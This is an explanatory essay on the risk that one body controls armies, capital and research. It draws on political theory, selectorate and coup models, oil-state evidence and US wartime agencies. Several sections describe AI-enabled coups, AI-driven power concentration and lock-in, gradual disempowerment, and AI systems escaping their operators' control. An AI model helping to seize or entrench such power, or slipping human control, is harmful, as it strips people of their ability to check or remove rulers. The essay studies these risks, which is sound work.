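# A single authority over armies, capital and research as a long-run risk

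## What is a single authority over armies, capital and research?

A single authority over armies, capital and research is one body that commands armed force, directs capital and controls research, either within one state or across the whole world. It could be a person, a cabinet, a party, a company or, in the more speculative versions, a machine. Commanding armed force means deciding whom soldiers and police fight and when they stop. Directing capital means deciding what to build and which ventures to fund, whether through ownership, taxation or central planning. Controlling research means choosing which questions scientists work on and who may use the results.

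Some governments have controlled a good part of their country's armies, capital and research for a time. The long-run risk is that one body gains control of all three and nobody can check or remove it for far longer than a war or a reign lasts. No such body exists today at world scale. The risk is speculative because the argument for it rests on political theory, partial historical analogies and guesses about future technology. Most recent writing on it concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), though the worry about concentrated power is much older than computers.

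### Power, checks and the place of research

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that one party to a social relationship gets its way even though others resist. Power in this sense comes in degrees, and if everybody happens to agree with a ruler, nobody can tell how much power the ruler has until somebody refuses an order. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 essay on AI governance, Stead and Hobbs borrow from Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Their definition is slightly wider because it also covers outcomes that nobody resists, such as a laboratory building something that no one else knows how to build. This suits a subject in which research matters as much as force.

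A check is another party's ability to refuse, expose, block or dismiss whoever holds power. Conscripts can refuse to fire, auditors can expose misconduct, courts can block orders, and an electorate or a party committee can dismiss a leader. Checks need not be legal or democratic. A palace guard that would desert an unpopular king is a check on him, and may well restrain him more than his parliament does.

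Another sociologist, Michael Mann, identified four sources of power: ideological (influence over what people believe and value), economic (control of production and exchange), military (organised violence) and political (a state's central administration of its territory). People can convert one into another, but imperfectly. For example, a general cannot order investors to trust the currency, and a billionaire who can finance a party cannot order an arrest. So in ordinary politics, whoever holds one source usually needs something from people who hold another.

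Mann does not list research separately, and there is a case for leaving it out, since it contributes to all four of his sources of power. It yields weapons, production methods and tools of administration, and it shapes what people take to be true. The case for listing it separately is that research largely determines what an authority and its rivals will be able to do in twenty years, whereas armies and capital largely determine what the authority can do this year. An authority that decides who may work on the next weapon has some say over whether it will ever face a rival. Stead and Hobbs partly separate research out by listing technological power and epistemic power (control over facts and knowledge), both of which include research, alongside political, economic and military power.

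Armies, capital and research do not include two of Mann's sources of power, the political and the ideological. A single authority over all three would necessarily have political power, because no body can run an army and an economy without an administration. It would not necessarily have ideological power. It could command the soldiers, the banks and the laboratories and still govern people who think it has no right to any of them, and their disbelief might last longer than any other check on it.

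### Singletons and extreme concentration

The most abstract version of this idea is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Below the top level, an enormous variety of independent agents can pursue their own ends, as they do in a liberal democracy. "World" means everything within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies could reach it.

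Bostrom uses "agency" broadly, to include a world government, a superintelligent machine, and even a set of values that every advanced culture comes to share. In his account, each of these can solve global coordination problems. He holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He also thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, though he offered this as an opinion about an open question.

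Stead and Hobbs define something that is bad by construction. Extreme AI-driven power concentration is a scenario in which AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes "structurally entrenched" so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The definition has three parts:

- **Acquisition.** AI has to be what gives the actor its power. The actor might have sole access to the most capable models or to the chips that run them, or it might combine AI with an asset that others lack, such as a state security apparatus.
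- **Disempowerment.** The actor has to use the power against a majority, whether by political, economic, military or ideological means. An actor who could subdue most people and leaves them alone falls outside the definition.
- **Entrenchment.** The result has to last. Among the mechanisms that Stead and Hobbs list are a capability lead that reinforces itself, a society that can no longer function without the ruler's AI systems, and values embedded in those systems, which could persist after a leader's death.

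Writers on long-run risk call this kind of entrenchment "lock-in", meaning a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer contest or reverse.

A single authority overlaps with a singleton and with extreme power concentration, but differs from both. A singleton is worldwide and may be harmless. Extreme power concentration harms a majority by definition and is caused by AI. A single authority could arise without AI, be limited to one country and govern tolerably well. Whether it is a long-run risk depends on how firmly it keeps control of armies, capital and research.

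### Three degrees of central control

A body *coordinates* armies, capital and research when it gets the separate groups that control them to act together, but each group remains free to withdraw. It *commands* them when generals, investors and laboratories take its orders, but somebody outside it can still dismiss it. It is *irremovable* when it commands all three and no election, court, mutiny, strike or foreign rival can remove it from power.

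Only the irremovable body is the long-run risk, because a mistake it makes in its first year could still be in force centuries later. A commanding body can also do terrible things before anyone gets rid of it, but afterwards people can repair some of the damage and try another arrangement.

It is not always clear whether an arrangement counts as a single authority. Coordination starts to become command once leaving would be ruinous, and a constitution can provide for dismissing an authority that no one would dare try to dismiss. Weber's test helps because it depends on what would happen if people with a grievance actually tried to leave or to dismiss the authority.

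The United Nations Security Council is at the weak end of the range. It can authorise sanctions and military action, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. It has no army, and governments decide whether to lend it troops. It directs no large pool of capital and runs no laboratories, so military force is the only one of the three capacities it coordinates. It is far from a singleton, because it cannot tax or stop a great power from defying it.

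A wartime cabinet is a much better candidate. It can come close to commanding armies, capital and research inside one country, and the people under it may find it hard to tell from a dictatorship. But a cabinet that answers to a parliament can still be removed. British voters turned Winston Churchill out of office in July 1945, before the war with Japan had ended. Such a cabinet also has enemies abroad whom it cannot overrule, so it fails Bostrom's definition as well.

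A dominant company may direct a great deal of capital and research, but it ordinarily commands no army and lives under a state that can tax it, split it up or close it. By the usual standard, it is therefore well short of a single authority. Stead and Hobbs argue, however, that a company controlling AI infrastructure on which governments depend could dictate terms to them and resist regulation. If the systems an army fights with also depended on that infrastructure, the company would have some control over military force too.

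The democratic world republic is the hardest case. Bostrom counts it as a possible kind of singleton, and it could command armies, capital and research everywhere. It would not be an extreme concentration in Stead and Hobbs's sense as long as its citizens really governed it. But a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, which seems to make it irremovable. The two claims are compatible if we separate the office-holders from the order they serve, because citizens might vote out every minister and still be unable to dissolve the republic. The ministers matter most for the long-run risk, and they would be operating the machinery for suppressing internal threats. Elections would remain a check only if that machinery could not be used against the voters, or if the people running it would refuse to use it that way.

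Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code is not a single authority, because nobody gives the orders. Such a code might, for example, require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people accept it and can monitor one another, joining benefits even those who dislike it, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole of world society. It does not fit Stead and Hobbs's definition, because no actor or small group holds the power. It could still be a lock-in, and one that is hard to end, since there is no ruler to overthrow. Lock-in and a single authority can therefore each exist without the other.

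### Why AI enters the subject

Rulers have always needed people, and AI might change that. As Stead and Hobbs point out, heads of state have relied on military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could mount a challenge or a coup. Political scientists use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in office. Ordinary people outside that coalition have had leverage because rulers needed them to work, serve in the army and enforce the law. AI systems that did these jobs and obeyed their operators would let a ruler manage with far fewer willing people. A ruler would also need fewer willing scientists, who can now resign, leak or emigrate. This assumes that AI becomes good enough to replace people in these roles and reliably does what its operators want. If it did not obey them, the ruler might lose control too, which is a different danger.

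A superintelligence would be an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. An intelligence explosion would be very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The group that came out ahead might have a decisive lead, which is a technological advantage large enough to overpower all rivals. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. Compute is the hardware and processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems.

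### How dispersed power is now

No state is close to holding most of the world's economic or military resources. The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates. Its output in 2025 was $30.76 trillion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), or 26 per cent of the $118.35 trillion world total in the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). The world total in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives the same share. For China, *IMF全球GDP榜出爐* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reports an IMF estimate of $19.63 trillion, or about 17 per cent.

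The order reverses under purchasing power parity, which values goods and services at the same prices in every country. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* cites World Bank figures of $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States. The American share of the world economy drops to about 15 per cent when measured against the IMF's parity-based total of $210.3 trillion, though this figure is rough because it mixes two institutions' estimates. Market rates are a better guide to what a state can buy abroad, including advanced chips, while parity rates are a better guide to how many soldiers and engineers it can pay at home.

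| Share of world total, 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% |
| Output at purchasing power parity | 15% | 20% |
| Military spending | 33% | 12% |

Military spending is more concentrated. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), puts the 2025 world total at $2,887 billion. The United States spent $954 billion, China an estimated $336 billion and Russia an estimated $190 billion, together about half the total. The American share fell by 4.3 percentage points in a year, partly because the United States cut military aid to other countries and partly because many other states spent more. The 32 members of NATO together spent 55 per cent of the total, but NATO coordinates forces that its members own. Annual spending is an imperfect measure of military strength because it leaves out weapons, including nuclear ones,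 that states bought in earlier decades.

A country's share can also be larger than the share its government controls. The American president commands the forces behind that 33 per cent, but private owners direct most of the capital behind the 26 per cent.

Compute is the closest proxy for control of AI research, and the shares are far larger. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. But these firms occupy different points in one supply chain and depend on each other. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips but relies on TSMC to make them.

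## Why would joining the three weaken the checks on power?

The best-known argument for keeping power in separate hands is about branches of government. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of his *Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French philosopher Montesquieu divided government into the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge individual cases. He thought anyone who holds power will extend it as far as they can, so one power has to be able to stop another.

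He worried that a ruler who both writes and enforces the laws could write an oppressive law and then enforce it oppressively, and that a judge who can also legislate could change the law to suit the defendant in front of him. If different people do these jobs, an oppressive plan needs the cooperation of people who did not draw it up.

James Madison took up the argument in 1788, when critics complained that the proposed US Constitution mixed the branches of government. In *Federalist, no. 47*, he agreed that giving legislative, executive and judicial power to the same people was the definition of tyranny, even if voters had elected them. But he denied that Montesquieu wanted the branches completely separate. The British king, whose constitution Montesquieu took as his model, could veto laws and appoint judges. Madison concluded that some mixing is harmless, but that liberty ends when the same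 people hold the whole power of two branches.

A constitution can declare the branches separate and still fail to keep them apart. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison wanted each office-holder to have the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to do it, so that one official's ambition would check another's. He also wanted their pay to be secure, because a judge whose salary the legislature could cut would be independent in name only. Madison still regarded the voters as the main control on government and these arrangements as a backup.

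This argument is about the legislature, executive and courts, which a country could keep apart even if the state owned every bank and laboratory. But Madison thought that people used rival interests in this way throughout private and public affairs, and his conditions apply quite well to armies, capital and research. We can ask whether a general, an investor or a scientist has the means to refuse an order, a reason to refuse it, and an income that the person giving the order cannot cut off.

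### Money as a check on the army

Montesquieu applied his argument to armies. He wanted the legislature to grant both money and command of the fleets and armies one year at a time. If it granted either permanently, the executive would no longer depend on the legislature.

The US Constitution contains a version of this rule. Congress may raise and support armies, but may not appropriate money for them for more than two years at a time. The navy has no such limit, because Madison and others thought that a government could not easily turn ships against its own citizens. Alexander Hamilton explained in *Federalist 26* (1787) how the limit was supposed to work. At least once every two years, members of Congress would have to debate whether to keep an army and vote on it in front of their constituents. The opposition would have a reason to object publicly, and the state legislatures would be watching.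 An army big enough to threaten the country would take years to build, so the plotters would have to keep their conspiracy secret through several elections.

Hamilton also reported the objection that an executive with a large enough army could use it to get money without asking Congress. He replied that nobody would have an excuse to build such an army in peacetime, but he admitted that if a war made one necessary, there was "neither preventative nor cure". So the power of the purse works best while the army is small, and badly once the army can collect its own revenue.

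*Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot* (Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell, 2026) points out that Congress helped to end the Vietnam War by refusing appropriations. It also mentions the Boland Amendment, which barred the Reagan administration from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Officials used their control of weapons to replace the money Congress had refused, secretly selling arms to Iran and passing some of the proceeds to the Contras. They were caught, partly because journalists and legislators outside the administration were free to investigate.

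Government lawyers have narrowed the two-year limit considerably. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024) traces the change to 1904, when officials asked whether the Army could pay patent royalties on guns and other equipment for more than two years. The Solicitor General advised that it could, because the limit covered supporting an army in the strict sense, not arming or equipping it. The Attorney General relied on this advice in 1948 for aircraft purchases. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this interpretation is correct.

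Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* (2026), by two legal scholars who think the 1904 advice was wrong, argues for reviving the limit. It reports that in 2025 Congress appropriated $156 billion of military funding for four years. By its rough estimate, this lowered the share of military funding that complies with its reading of the limit from 83 to 68 per cent. A defender of the 1904 advice would count most of this money as lawful. But on either reading, the limit now applies most clearly to soldiers' pay and least clearly to weapons. An army that replaced soldiers with machines would therefore need fewer of the votes that Hamilton relied on.

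### How each capacity restrains the others

Whoever controls money can restrain research too, because laboratories need money for salaries, equipment and compute, and a funder who dislikes a project can decline to pay for it. Researchers have some power over both investors and generals, because neither group can do the research itself. Researchers can refuse a project, publish what they find or take their skills to a competitor. Soldiers and police have a less visible power over the owners of capital, since a company owns a factory or a patent only as long as somebody will enforce its claim.

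In a 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, the AI company Anthropic tried, as a research organisation, to restrain an army. Its contract terms ruled out using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Arab News' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* reported that executives thought this could cost the company billions of dollars.

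The courts have split so far. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was baseless and that the government had imposed it in retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. That ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

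People will disagree about whether a private company should be able to restrict an elected government's army, but Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon, and it had what Madison thought a check required. It had the means, since it wrote the restrictions into its product, and it had customers and investors whom the Pentagon did not control. The government responded by targeting its income. Anthropic's refusal was a fairly weak check, because the Pentagon could look for another supplier, and one laboratory's refusal stops a project only if the others refuse too.

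A single body that controls the army, the capital and the laboratories can pay for research out of its own revenue, without having to persuade a legislature or an investor. The laboratories supply weapons only to its army. The army secures the revenue by collecting taxes, seizing assets or frightening anyone who might object, and the revenue pays for more research. The body can order each of these steps, whereas under divided control each would require a deal between people with different interests, any of whom could refuse.

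Joint control removes the outsiders who could have stopped this loop, but it doesn't guarantee that each round makes the authority stronger. Confiscation discourages people from producing things worth confiscating, and frightened scientists may do poor work.

The table below lists three orders and the people who could refuse them. The last column assumes that AI systems do most of the fighting, administration and research, and that they obey their operators.

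| Order | Divided control | Joint control | Joint control with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on protesters | Soldiers and officers; a legislature can later cut off funds | Soldiers and officers | The few people who operate the weapons |
| Pay for a larger army | Legislators, lenders, taxpayers | Treasury officials; workers who strike or evade tax | The few people who run the automated industries |
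| Build a new weapon | Companies, universities, individual scientists | Individual scientists, who have no other employer | The few engineers who run the research systems |

Joint control removes many of the organisations that could refuse to cooperate. Individuals can still refuse, but they have more to lose because the same body controls their wages, their next job and the police. Automation then replaces most of those individuals. Much of the argument depends on which of these two separate changes we are discussing.

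### Whose support does a ruler need?

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory, an account of why the number of a ruler's indispensable supporters matters. The ruler draws these supporters, called the winning coalition, from the selectorate, which is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The coalition might be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

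A ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and monopolies, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Suppose the ruler has 1,000 coins, and a water system costs all 1,000 and is worth one coin to each person. If the coalition has 10 members, the ruler can give them 100 coins each, which they will prefer to the water. If it has 10,000 members, each would get only a tenth of a coin, so they will prefer the water. A ruler with a large coalition therefore tends to provide public goods even if he is selfish.

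The size of the selectorate also matters, because it affects how loyal the ruler's supporters are. A supporter who deserts to a challenger may not get a place in the challenger's coalition. In the simplest version of the theory, the deserter's chance of a place is W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. If the ruler needs 10 people out of a million, the chance is 1 in 100,000, so his supporters are very loyal. If he needs 10 out of 20, the chance is 1 in 2, and he has to pay them well to keep them.

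Selectorate theory doesn't treat control of research or capital separately, but it fairly clearly implies that officials would have more reason to stay loyal to a single authority that controlled both. A minister who falls out with an ordinary government can work for a bank or a university. If the government owns the banks and universities, he loses those options along with his post. Automation would also shrink the coalition of supporters that the ruler needs to stay in power.

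A ruler with a tiny coalition would not necessarily be safe. If only fifteen engineers in the country could run his AI systems and he needed ten of them, W/S would be two-thirds. The engineers would be expensive to keep and dangerous to offend. The theory predicts the most loyalty when a ruler needs very few people and can easily replace them, so his safety would depend heavily on whether the remaining jobs require rare skills.

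The evidence for the theory is mixed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that governments with larger winning coalitions provide more public goods. But larger coalitions mostly occur in democracies, so it is difficult to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy's other features. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the statistical method used to separate them was biased, and that many of the results did not hold up once the bias was corrected. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied with new tests, which they thought supported the theory. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, but it's hard to deny that rulers take more notice of people they need.

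### Coups as coordination games

A ruler's supporters can rarely bring the ruler down alone, so each needs to know what the others will do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is mainly a matter of participants working this out. He compared coup attempts around the world and interviewed participants in several attempts in Ghana.

Singh thinks that a coup is usually a coordination game, in which each person wants above all to do what the others do, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Most officers have preferences about who should govern, but they care more about ending up on the winning side and not having to fight other parts of their own army. An officer therefore does best by joining the coup if he expects the rest to join, and by staying loyal if he expects them to stay loyal, so either outcome is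 stable once everybody expects it.

This explains why people who plan coups are so keen to capture the radio station. A broadcast announcing that the coup has already succeeded can help make it true, even if the plotters have very few troops, because every officer hears it and knows the others have heard it too.

The same officers might coordinate to protect the public by refusing to fire on a crowd, or to harm it by joining a coup against an elected government. A single authority has an advantage because it can influence what officers expect one another to do. It pays the broadcasters, controls the technology that officers use to communicate, and can promote people who seem likely to report a conspiracy. An automated army might remove the need for officers to coordinate at all. Whoever could issue valid commands to the system would control the army, without having to guess what a colonel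 in another city would do.

### Twenty commanders and one machine

An unlawful order can be much less likely to succeed when many people have to carry it out. Suppose that a ruler's order needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom independently complies with probability 0.9. The probability that all of them comply is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If one AI system does the work of all 20 and also complies with probability 0.9, the ruler succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

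The example depends on several assumptions, and independence is the least realistic of them. Commanders attend the same academies, watch the same news and look to each other for a lead. Suppose that with probability c they all follow a common cue, which tells them to comply 90 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they decide independently. Then the probability that all 20 comply is:

0.9c + 0.12(1 − c)

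If c is 0, this is 12 per cent, as before. If c is 0.5, it is 51 per cent. If c is 1, it is 90 per cent, and the 20 commanders are no better a safeguard than the one machine. For 20 AI systems built from the same model, c would probably be close to 1, because a prompt or a flaw that made one of them comply would tend to make the rest comply too. So we'd need to know whether the systems have different developers, training and people in charge of them, as well as how many there are.

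Correlation also makes it more likely that everyone refuses. The probability that all 20 commanders refuse is practically zero if they decide independently, but 5 per cent if c is 0.5. This matters for a ruler who could survive a few refusals but not a general mutiny.

The example also assumes that the ruler needs every commander. If he can spare two of them, independent commanders give him what he wants 68 per cent of the time. If he can spare three, the figure is 87 per cent. If he can spare four, it is 96 per cent, which is better for him than the machine. Dividing an order among many people therefore protects the public only when most of those people are indispensable. Twenty officials who each hold one of the keys to a weapon are indispensable, but twenty commanders who each control a few thousand interchangeable soldiers may not be.

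Finally, the ruler may get a second try by dismissing everyone who refuses and appointing replacements. If the replacements are as likely to comply as the original appointees were, each post has a 99 per cent chance of being filled by somebody who complies, and the chance of filling all 20 this way rises from 12 to 82 per cent. Madison insisted on secure pay and independent appointments to guard against this risk. In practice, a commander who has refused an order still has his soldiers and may also refuse to leave.

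Nobody has measured the 0.9, and there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for a machine and a colonel. Developers might build a system that refuses unlawful orders more reliably than people do, or an operator might remove its ability to refuse any order. The calculation covers only the case where the two are equally obedient.

### Governments that do not need taxpayers

People can restrain a government by refusing to carry out its orders. Citizens who never receive an order can also restrain it if it depends on their taxes. They can work less, hide their income or demand a say in how it spends the money. A government that gets its revenue from somewhere else has less reason to listen to them.

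Researchers usually test this idea on oil states. Economists call income from a scarce resource, beyond the cost of extracting it, a rent, and they call a state that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and other factors. He suggested three reasons: oil governments can keep taxes low and buy support, afford larger security forces, and grow rich without the education and skilled work that tend to help citizens organise.

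Countries with oil may, however, differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) tried to avoid this problem by following individual countries over much longer periods. It found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and some of its results suggested that they became less so.

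Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears after about 1980 and that the earlier decades conceal it. Before the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the world's oil and kept a large part of the profits. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the profits themselves. If this is right, the effect requires the government to control the oil income, not just the country to be rich in oil. That would make the oil evidence more relevant to a single authority, which would control capital by definition, than to a country where capital is privately owned.

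Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), used the timing and size of oil discoveries, which governments cannot easily choose. He estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels pushes a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. Norway is a good counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. I think the evidence supports the modest claim that controlling large rents makes it easier for an already unaccountable government to stay that way. It is much weaker evidence that rents can destroy an established democracy.

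### Automated labour

Two works from 2025 apply similar reasoning to AI. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI directly with oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because they depend on the income people produce. If AI systems produce that income instead, those in charge will have less reason to pay for schools, health care or anything else that keeps a population productive. Drago and Laine expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then work upwards, until a few people at the top command a workforce of machines.

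*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human workers, audiences, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, each system may drift away from what people want, and a change in one can speed up the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to influence legislation, which might then make it easier to replace more workers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the outcome of this process as humans being unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. The process doesn't require a coup, an AI that seeks power, or a single authority, and a ruler who relied on such systems might lose control along with everyone else.

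Oil is an imperfect comparison, and it understates the problem in one respect, because an oil state's rulers still have to hire soldiers, police and clerks and keep them content. AI could supply the revenue and also do this work. Large projects have needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that a billionaire who wants more work done today has to find willing people with the right skills, and that organisations become unwieldy as they grow. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more compute and run more copies. Money would turn into labour much faster, and that labour could then be used to get more money or power.

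In other respects the comparison is too gloomy. A government can seize oil wells because they sit in one place, but many companies in several countries might sell AI at low prices, and ordinary people would then share the benefits. Hadshar thinks AI tools might also help large numbers of people coordinate, which could give a majority more influence than it has now. Voters in a democracy would still have their votes after losing their jobs. 80,000 Hours replies that elections might be too infrequent to have much influence if AI were changing everything between them, but this is a guess about the pace of change.

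The checks on power would depend heavily on who owned the AI. If private companies owned it, the government would have to bargain with them for revenue, roughly as governments did with foreign oil companies before the 1970s. The companies might dominate the government, but there would still be two sides. If the government owned the AI, or the companies took over the government, the bargaining would stop. This is one of the clearer reasons to think that joint control adds to the danger of automation.

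### Would factions inside the authority be enough?

A sceptic might say that no authority is really single. Its generals compete with its police chiefs, its ministries compete for money, and its scientists exaggerate their results to get more funding. A ruler cannot supervise everything himself, so he has to delegate to people who have their own aims. On this view, if armies, capital and research were joined under one ruler, the old rivalries would continue inside the authority and still restrain him.

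Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that this requires accurate information about what is happening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals are close enough to the controller's. A body that runs an army, an economy and a scientific establishment will find each of these requirements difficult to meet. Subordinates may hide bad news, and an official who dislikes an order can carry it out slowly. The more the authority is responsible for, the more opportunities they have to do these things.

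Montesquieu discussed Venice, which had separate councils for making laws, carrying them out and judging cases. He accepted that the councils moderated one another to some extent, because the nobles did not always agree and the number of magistrates slowed things down. But all the councils drew their members from the same body of nobles, so he thought they amounted to almost a single power. They could protect one nobleman from another, but were much less use to a Venetian who was not a noble.

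The factions inside a single authority would have a similar weakness. A general who resists the finance ministry usually wants a larger share of the budget, and has no particular reason to defend the people who pay for it. He also depends on the ruler for his position and salary, which is the dependence Madison wanted to prevent. Autocrats do fall to their own colleagues, and a ruler who fears this may behave more cautiously. But a general who overthrows the ruler takes over the army, the capital and the laboratories together, so the single authority remains in place.

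Joining the three capacities weakens the checks on power but does not abolish them. As long as the authority needs large numbers of people, those people can refuse, stall, desert or conspire, and some will have friends and relatives among the public. Automation threatens these remaining checks more directly than joint control does. But a ruler who replaced his officials with AI agents would still be delegating, and would need a way to know whether the agents were doing what he wanted. If only a handful of engineers could tell him, they would have much of the leverage that generals and ministers have now.

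## What happened when states put all three under central direction?

The governments that have come closest to a single authority were fighting a total war or preparing for one. From 1941 to 1945, the United States government directed its armed forces and much of the country's industry and research, and it had dismantled most of these controls by the end of 1947. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party directed all three for about six decades, and nobody outside the party could remove it from power.

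### The War Production Board

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board by executive order in January 1942 and put Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, in charge. The board told factories to stop making cars and start making weapons, decided who got scarce materials, and banned production it thought inessential. It employed roughly 20,000 people at its height and supervised the production of about $185 billion of munitions and supplies. But the army and navy kept placing their own orders, so Nelson did not control most of the money.

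From late 1942 the board's main tool was the Controlled Materials Plan. The army, the navy and other claimants estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each claimant a share to divide among its contractors. This was central planning of only three metals, and private firms still owned most of the factories and made profits.

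Nelson had less power than his title suggested. In 1942 the board's economists, including Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, calculated that the military's plans for 1943 exceeded what the economy could produce. General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply, wanted their analysis hidden, but the economists did not work for the military, which helped them win the argument. After some weeks the services cut the programme from about $93 billion to $80 billion.

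In May 1943 Roosevelt set up another office above the board to settle such disputes. Congress had more control over the board, because the statute behind its power to allocate materials would expire at the end of 1944 unless Congress renewed it, and Congress could end it sooner without the president's signature. The board closed in November 1945 and passed its remaining controls to a smaller agency.

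### Bush's research office

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) directed civilian research for the war. It grew out of a committee the engineer Vannevar Bush had persuaded Roosevelt to create in June 1940. In *Executive Order 8807*, Roosevelt (1941) placed the office inside his own Executive Office, under a national emergency he had declared a month earlier. Bush reported directly to him.

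The office was small for what it did. At its peak it had 850 full-time employees and 1,500 people in all, according to Gross and Sampat (2022) in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. Its budget rose from $6.2 million in its committee's first year to $142.5 million in 1942–43, and it spent about $536 million in total on more than 2,500 contracts. Scientists in its specialist sections drafted projects with military officers, and a committee voted on them each week. Bush made the final decision and could approve urgent requests immediately.

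The office paid universities and companies to do research instead of building its own laboratories. Contracts stated the problem and left the method to the researchers. They typically ran for about six months, and it was understood that the office would extend them if the research went well. Roosevelt (1942), in *Executive Order 9219*, gave the office the emergency contracting powers of the Secretaries of War and the Navy, which freed it from many of the usual rules on government purchases.

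This gave Bush great influence over American science. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, the office's research involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists. Ten states received about 90 per cent of the money, and critics in Congress complained that a few universities and big companies were getting nearly everything.

Bush's contractors could still refuse him. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any patents, and several companies would not sign because they feared losing the right to use their own inventions while competitors got licences. After long negotiations, the office offered companies the first right to patent their inventions in return for a free licence for military use. It kept the stricter terms for medical research and for large university projects such as radar. Bush also had to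 work around the Naval Research Laboratory, which saw his organisation as a competitor.

Truman ended the office in December 1947. His order, *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, was based on two spending laws, one of which took back surplus wartime appropriations. The army, navy, public health service and new atomic agency inherited much of the work. A second order, *Executive Order 9912* (Truman Library), set up a committee to discuss federal research, and the head of each agency involved chose a representative. Several agencies now had to negotiate decisions on which one director had previously had the final say.

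Truman also vetoed a bill to create a national science foundation in August 1947, because its director would not have answered to the president. Congress created the foundation in 1950 with a director appointed by the president. Bush and many other scientists had wanted more independence from politicians, so the aim of dispersing control over research sometimes conflicted with the aim of making it accountable to voters.

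### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb programme began under Bush and moved to the Army in 1942 and 1943, when it needed industrial plants that a civilian research office could not build. General Leslie Groves ran the programme for the Army, spent about $2 billion and decided which scientists could discuss their work with one another. Within the project he came close to commanding all three capacities, though he answered to the Secretary of War and the president.

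Groves also got what he wanted from other agencies. In September 1942 he asked Nelson for the highest priority rating for materials. Nelson refused, then signed after Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to stop.

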